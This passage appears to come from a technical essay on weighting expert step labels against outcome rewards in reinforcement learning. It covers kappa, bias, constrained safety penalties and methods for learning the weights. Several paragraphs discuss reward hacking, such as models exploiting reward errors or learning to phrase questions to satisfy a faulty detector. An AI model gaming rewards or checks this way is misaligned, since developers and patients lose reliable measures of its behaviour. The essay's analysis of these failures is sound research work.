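Step labels are most dangerous when experts agree because they share a bias. With many outcomes and a κ of 0.69, a developer who assumes no bias would give the step labels a share of 0.41. If the squared bias is actually 0.5, the squared error is over 40% higher than with answers alone.

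### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that both signals estimate the same thing. If the developer wants sound reasoning as well as right answers, the answer-based estimate is the biased one, because it gives credit to lucky solutions. The developer must then add its squared bias to v_o wherever v_o appears. For example, if there are many outcomes, the squared answer bias is 0.5, and the step labels are unbiased with a κ of 0.20, this correction raises the step share from 0.17 to 0.55. Collecting more outcomes lowers the share again, but never below 0.5.

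In *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026), reinforcement learning on final answers alone made models worse at abductive logic problems, which involve reasoning back from observations to an explanation. Giving 20% of the weight to matching a reference line of reasoning was enough to reverse the decline.

The two estimates may also be correlated, for instance because annotators saw the final answer before judging the steps. The step labels then partly repeat what the outcomes show. When there are many outcomes and the step labels are unbiased with a κ of 0.20, a correlation of about 0.22 lowers the best step share from 0.17 to 0.10.

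A more serious problem is that estimation averages errors, while reinforcement learning trains the model to exploit the errors that raise its reward. Gupta and Joshi conclude that whether errors follow a pattern matters more than how often they occur. In one experiment they describe, a model still reached 72.0% on a mathematics test after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% for correct rewards. In another, a checker wrongly rewarded responses containing the word "python", and accuracy ended at 0.6% instead of 85.6%. Random errors can still be harmful, since a different model collapsed when 30% of questions had reversed rewards.

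The relevant b is therefore the bias on the steps the model will write after training, which can be much larger than the bias on today's sample. This is another reason to start with a low weight, and either reduce it during training or restrict it to groups without a right answer.

Kappa can also give a wrong estimate of label error, for example when all raters guess on the same hard cases, but on its own this does less harm. If the formula uses a κ of 0.20 when 0.10 would be correct, the step share when there are few outcomes is 0.67 instead of 0.50, which still keeps 89% of the improvement.

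### Safety requirements as constraints

A required safety check should be kept out of this average because the formula lowers the step weight as outcomes accumulate. A medical model should not become less careful about drug allergies because its developer has obtained more biopsy results. *SafeDojo* (2026), a paper on robot control, points out that with a fixed safety penalty, training can still favour behaviour that breaks the safety limit if the reward is high enough.

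The alternative is to maximise the main reward subject to a limit, for example that the model omits a required allergy question in at most 1% of consultations. In the standard method, each omission costs a penalty m, and after every update

m ← max(0, m + a(C − d))

where C is the measured omission rate, d is the limit and a sets the speed of adjustment. If a is 1 and the model omits the question 12% of the time, m rises by 0.11. Once the rate is below 1%, m slowly falls. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate, which a clinician can understand and debate, and training finds the penalty needed to reach it.

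Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) adapted this method to GRPO in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*. They found that standardising the reward and each penalty separately before adding them works better. Adding them first makes them share one standard deviation, so raising one penalty also changes the effective strength of the others. In tests on a simple grid world, simulated driving and mathematics, their version kept to the limits better without losing task performance.

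But standardising cancels any penalty that all rollouts in a group share, which matters for rare behaviours. If every rollout omits the allergy question, the constraint has no influence on that group, however large m becomes. A model that never asks the question must first learn to ask it from examples.

The limit also applies only to what the detector reports. If a detector wrongly reports an omission in 5% of consultations where the model did ask, the measured rate cannot fall below a 1% limit. The penalty then keeps rising, and the model learns to phrase questions to satisfy the detector. A model could also meet the limit by asking every patient about everything. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) addresses a similar problem in chatbots by setting two limits, one on harmful help and one on refusing harmless requests. A medical system could likewise limit unnecessary questions.

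A model can violate even a well-measured constraint. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that a model may break the limit while the penalty is still adjusting. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty that applies only above the limit, but its guarantee holds only on average, not for each response. If a single omission could be fatal, ordinary software should block the prescription until someone has recorded the patient's allergies.

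None of these methods can settle a dispute about the requirement itself. A soft label would be a poor compromise, because a model trained to imitate a 60–40 split among experts would make the check for about 60% of similar patients, which neither side considers right. Someone accountable for the system, such as a hospital's medication safety committee, has to decide. The committee could enforce the check only in cases where nearly all experts require it, and give the disputed cases little or no weight. If the check takes little effort, as an allergy question does, the committee could adopt the stricter rule. An additional biopsy places a real burden on patients, so the committee needs evidence about its harms and benefits, not only a count of opinions. The developer should record the decision and the objections so that others can revisit the rule when new evidence appears.

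### Setting the weights in practice

At least two experts first label a sample of steps independently, without seeing the final answer. Developers should then calculate kappa separately for each type of step because, as Artstein notes in a chapter on annotator agreement, overall figures can hide differences between items and between annotators. The sample also needs to be fairly large. For balanced labels with a kappa of 0.40, the 95% interval is about 0.22 to 0.58 with 100 steps and about 0.31 to 0.49 with 400.

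The next task is to find out why the experts disagree. Reidsma and Carletta, in *Reliability Measurement without Limits* (2008), suggest testing whether one rater's label predicts the other's on only the items where the two disagree. If it does, the disagreement contains a pattern that a model could learn. This test needs at least three categories, because raters who disagree on a yes-or-no label always give opposite answers. For such labels, developers can instead compare how often each rater says "yes". In the earlier example with two dermatologists, A alone saw globules in 20 lesions and B alone in 10. Chance would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten, so it is only weak evidence that the dermatologists use different thresholds.

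It also helps to have raters label some steps twice, because they can often contradict themselves. For *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) had 16 crowdworkers label 200 disputed texts twice, two weeks apart. The crowdworkers contradicted themselves on about 26% of texts and each other on about 33%, so inconsistency could account for most of the disagreement. Individual cases were much harder to explain. Two researchers tried to sort the texts into subjective, ambiguous and straightforward, but their own kappas were between 0.02 and 0.47, and the categories did not explain how often the crowdworkers had agreed.

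Developers should then test whether each label predicts outcomes on held-out cases, both for individual raters and for the majority. They should also check whether the label adds anything to the predictions of a model trained on answers. If it adds nothing, its weight can be zero, unless its purpose is to catch unsound reasoning or enforce a requirement.

The formula gives starting weights for the remaining step types. Repeating each estimate on resampled data and measuring how much it varies gives v_o and v_s. Where the bias is uncertain, half the calculated share is a reasonable choice.

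Before using a learned scorer to apply the labels in reinforcement learning, developers should look for weaknesses in the scorer. Arunkumar and colleagues tested their checkers on explanations whose quality they controlled, including some padded with irrelevant reasons. Experts could pad a sound solution or remove a necessary step from it, then check that its score falls.

Finally, developers should train with several values of λ, including zero, because the best value varies a great deal:

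- In *SCRIBE* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model to use tools, a step share of 0.3 was best on all three tests. On AIME problems, accuracy was 63.3% at 0.3, 51.7% at both 0.1 and 0.5, and 33.4% at 0.7.
- In *OASES* (2026), on answering questions by searching, the best step weight was 0.6 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.2 for a 14-billion-parameter one. This fits the formula if the larger model's outcomes are more informative, but two models are too few to show it.
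- In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), small models solved 63.7% of grade-school problems after training on step rewards alone and 53.8% after training on outcomes alone. A step share of 0.1 gave only 49.3%, a dip that the formula does not predict.

Experts who did not label the training data should also review solutions, without knowing which λ each model was trained with, to compare how sound the models' reasoning is. This takes a lot of expert time, because reliably distinguishing a model with flawed reasoning in 12% of its right answers from one with 8% would require reading about 880 right answers from each. It makes sense to first drop the values of λ that clearly reduce accuracy, then have experts compare the two or three that remain.

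### Learning the weights during training

Some methods set the weights automatically. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, trained one model to recognise objects and estimate distances in street scenes. They found that performance was very sensitive to hand-set weights, so they made the model learn a noise level σ for each task. For two squared-error losses, the objective is

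L_answer/(2σ_1²) + L_step/(2σ_2²) + log σ_1 + log σ_2

A noisier task gets a larger σ and therefore less weight, and the logarithms stop σ from growing without limit. For a given loss, the best σ² equals that loss, so each task's weight is inversely proportional to its loss.

This resembles dividing by v_s, but it has no term corresponding to b². A consistent bias is easy to predict, so it leads to a small loss and a large weight. In the mouth-lesion study by Mahmood and colleagues, assessor 3 marked dividing cells in 91% of lesions and assessor 2 in 21%. A model that always predicted each assessor's average would have a squared error of 0.08 for assessor 3 and 0.16 for assessor 2. With those errors, the method would give assessor 3's labels twice the weight, although they contain almost no information about cancer.

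Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues (2024), in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning*, found that learned noise levels adapt slowly. In one experiment, the noise levels took about a quarter of the training time to recover from poor starting values. The researchers instead calculate the weights directly from the inverse of each loss, with one setting that controls how evenly the weights are spread. This did about as well as searching over fixed weights and took less computation. With only an answer loss and a step loss, however, a search over λ is practical, and developers can judge its results by expert review as well as by the loss.

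A newer method for reinforcement learning can move the weights in the wrong direction for disputed steps. *SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation divided by its mean, on the theory that a reward that hardly varies adds little to further training. When models were trained with GRPO to call software tools, this raised accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% for a smaller model and from 36.3% to 36.4% for a larger one. Those rewards were based on the format and correctness of the calls, so they did not depend on disputed judgements.

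Random errors in disputed step scores would increase their spread and therefore their weight. The formula would also raise the step weight as the model improves. A step score whose standard deviation is half its mean gets about 10% of the weight when 5% of answers are right and 50% when 80% are right. The step scores would then have the most influence late in training, when the model has had the most time to learn to exploit them.

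### The case for a kappa cutoff

It would be simpler to train only on step labels whose kappa exceeds a fixed value, such as 0.6. An auditor could easily check that a label passed, nobody would have to estimate a bias, and developers would have less room to adjust the weights until they got the result they wanted.

However, there is no standard minimum for agreement between raters. *Inter-examiner reliability study of physical examination procedures to assess the cervical spine* mentions a proposed minimum kappa of 0.40 for clinical tests, but adds that tests below it may still be useful. *Digital physiotherapy assessment vs conventional face-to-face physiotherapy assessment* lists minimum values of Krippendorff's alpha: 0.67 for acceptable data and 0.80 for reliable data. *Systematic CT evaluation of reduction and hardware positioning*, on heel fractures, required at least 0.60, but that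 was for an intraclass correlation averaged over several raters.

Reidsma and Carletta used a simulation to show why no single kappa cutoff can work. They generated cases in which one feature predicted one of five labels, corrupted the labels to produce kappas from 0 to 1, and trained a neural network on them. When the errors were random, the network learned well even at very low kappas, and its true accuracy was higher than its measured accuracy because some test labels were wrong. When raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too. The test labels contained the same bias, so measured accuracy was too high, sometimes even when kappa was above 0.8.

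A kappa cutoff of 0.6 would discard all six features in the 2025 study by Mahmood and colleagues, although together they predicted cancer better than standard grading did. It would also reject a kappa of 0.59 and accept one of 0.61, although a sample of a few hundred steps could not distinguish the two. The formula gives both a share of about 0.86 when there are few outcomes.

Developers can make a weighting rule nearly as easy to audit as a strict cutoff by publishing the formula, the agreement figures and the values of λ they will test before training starts. A low kappa is still a good reason to investigate why annotators disagree. A strict cutoff also makes sense for the detector behind a safety constraint, because the detector's errors directly determine whether the model can meet the constraint. That cutoff should apply separately to the detector's rates of missed omissions and false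 alarms, since kappa combines the two.
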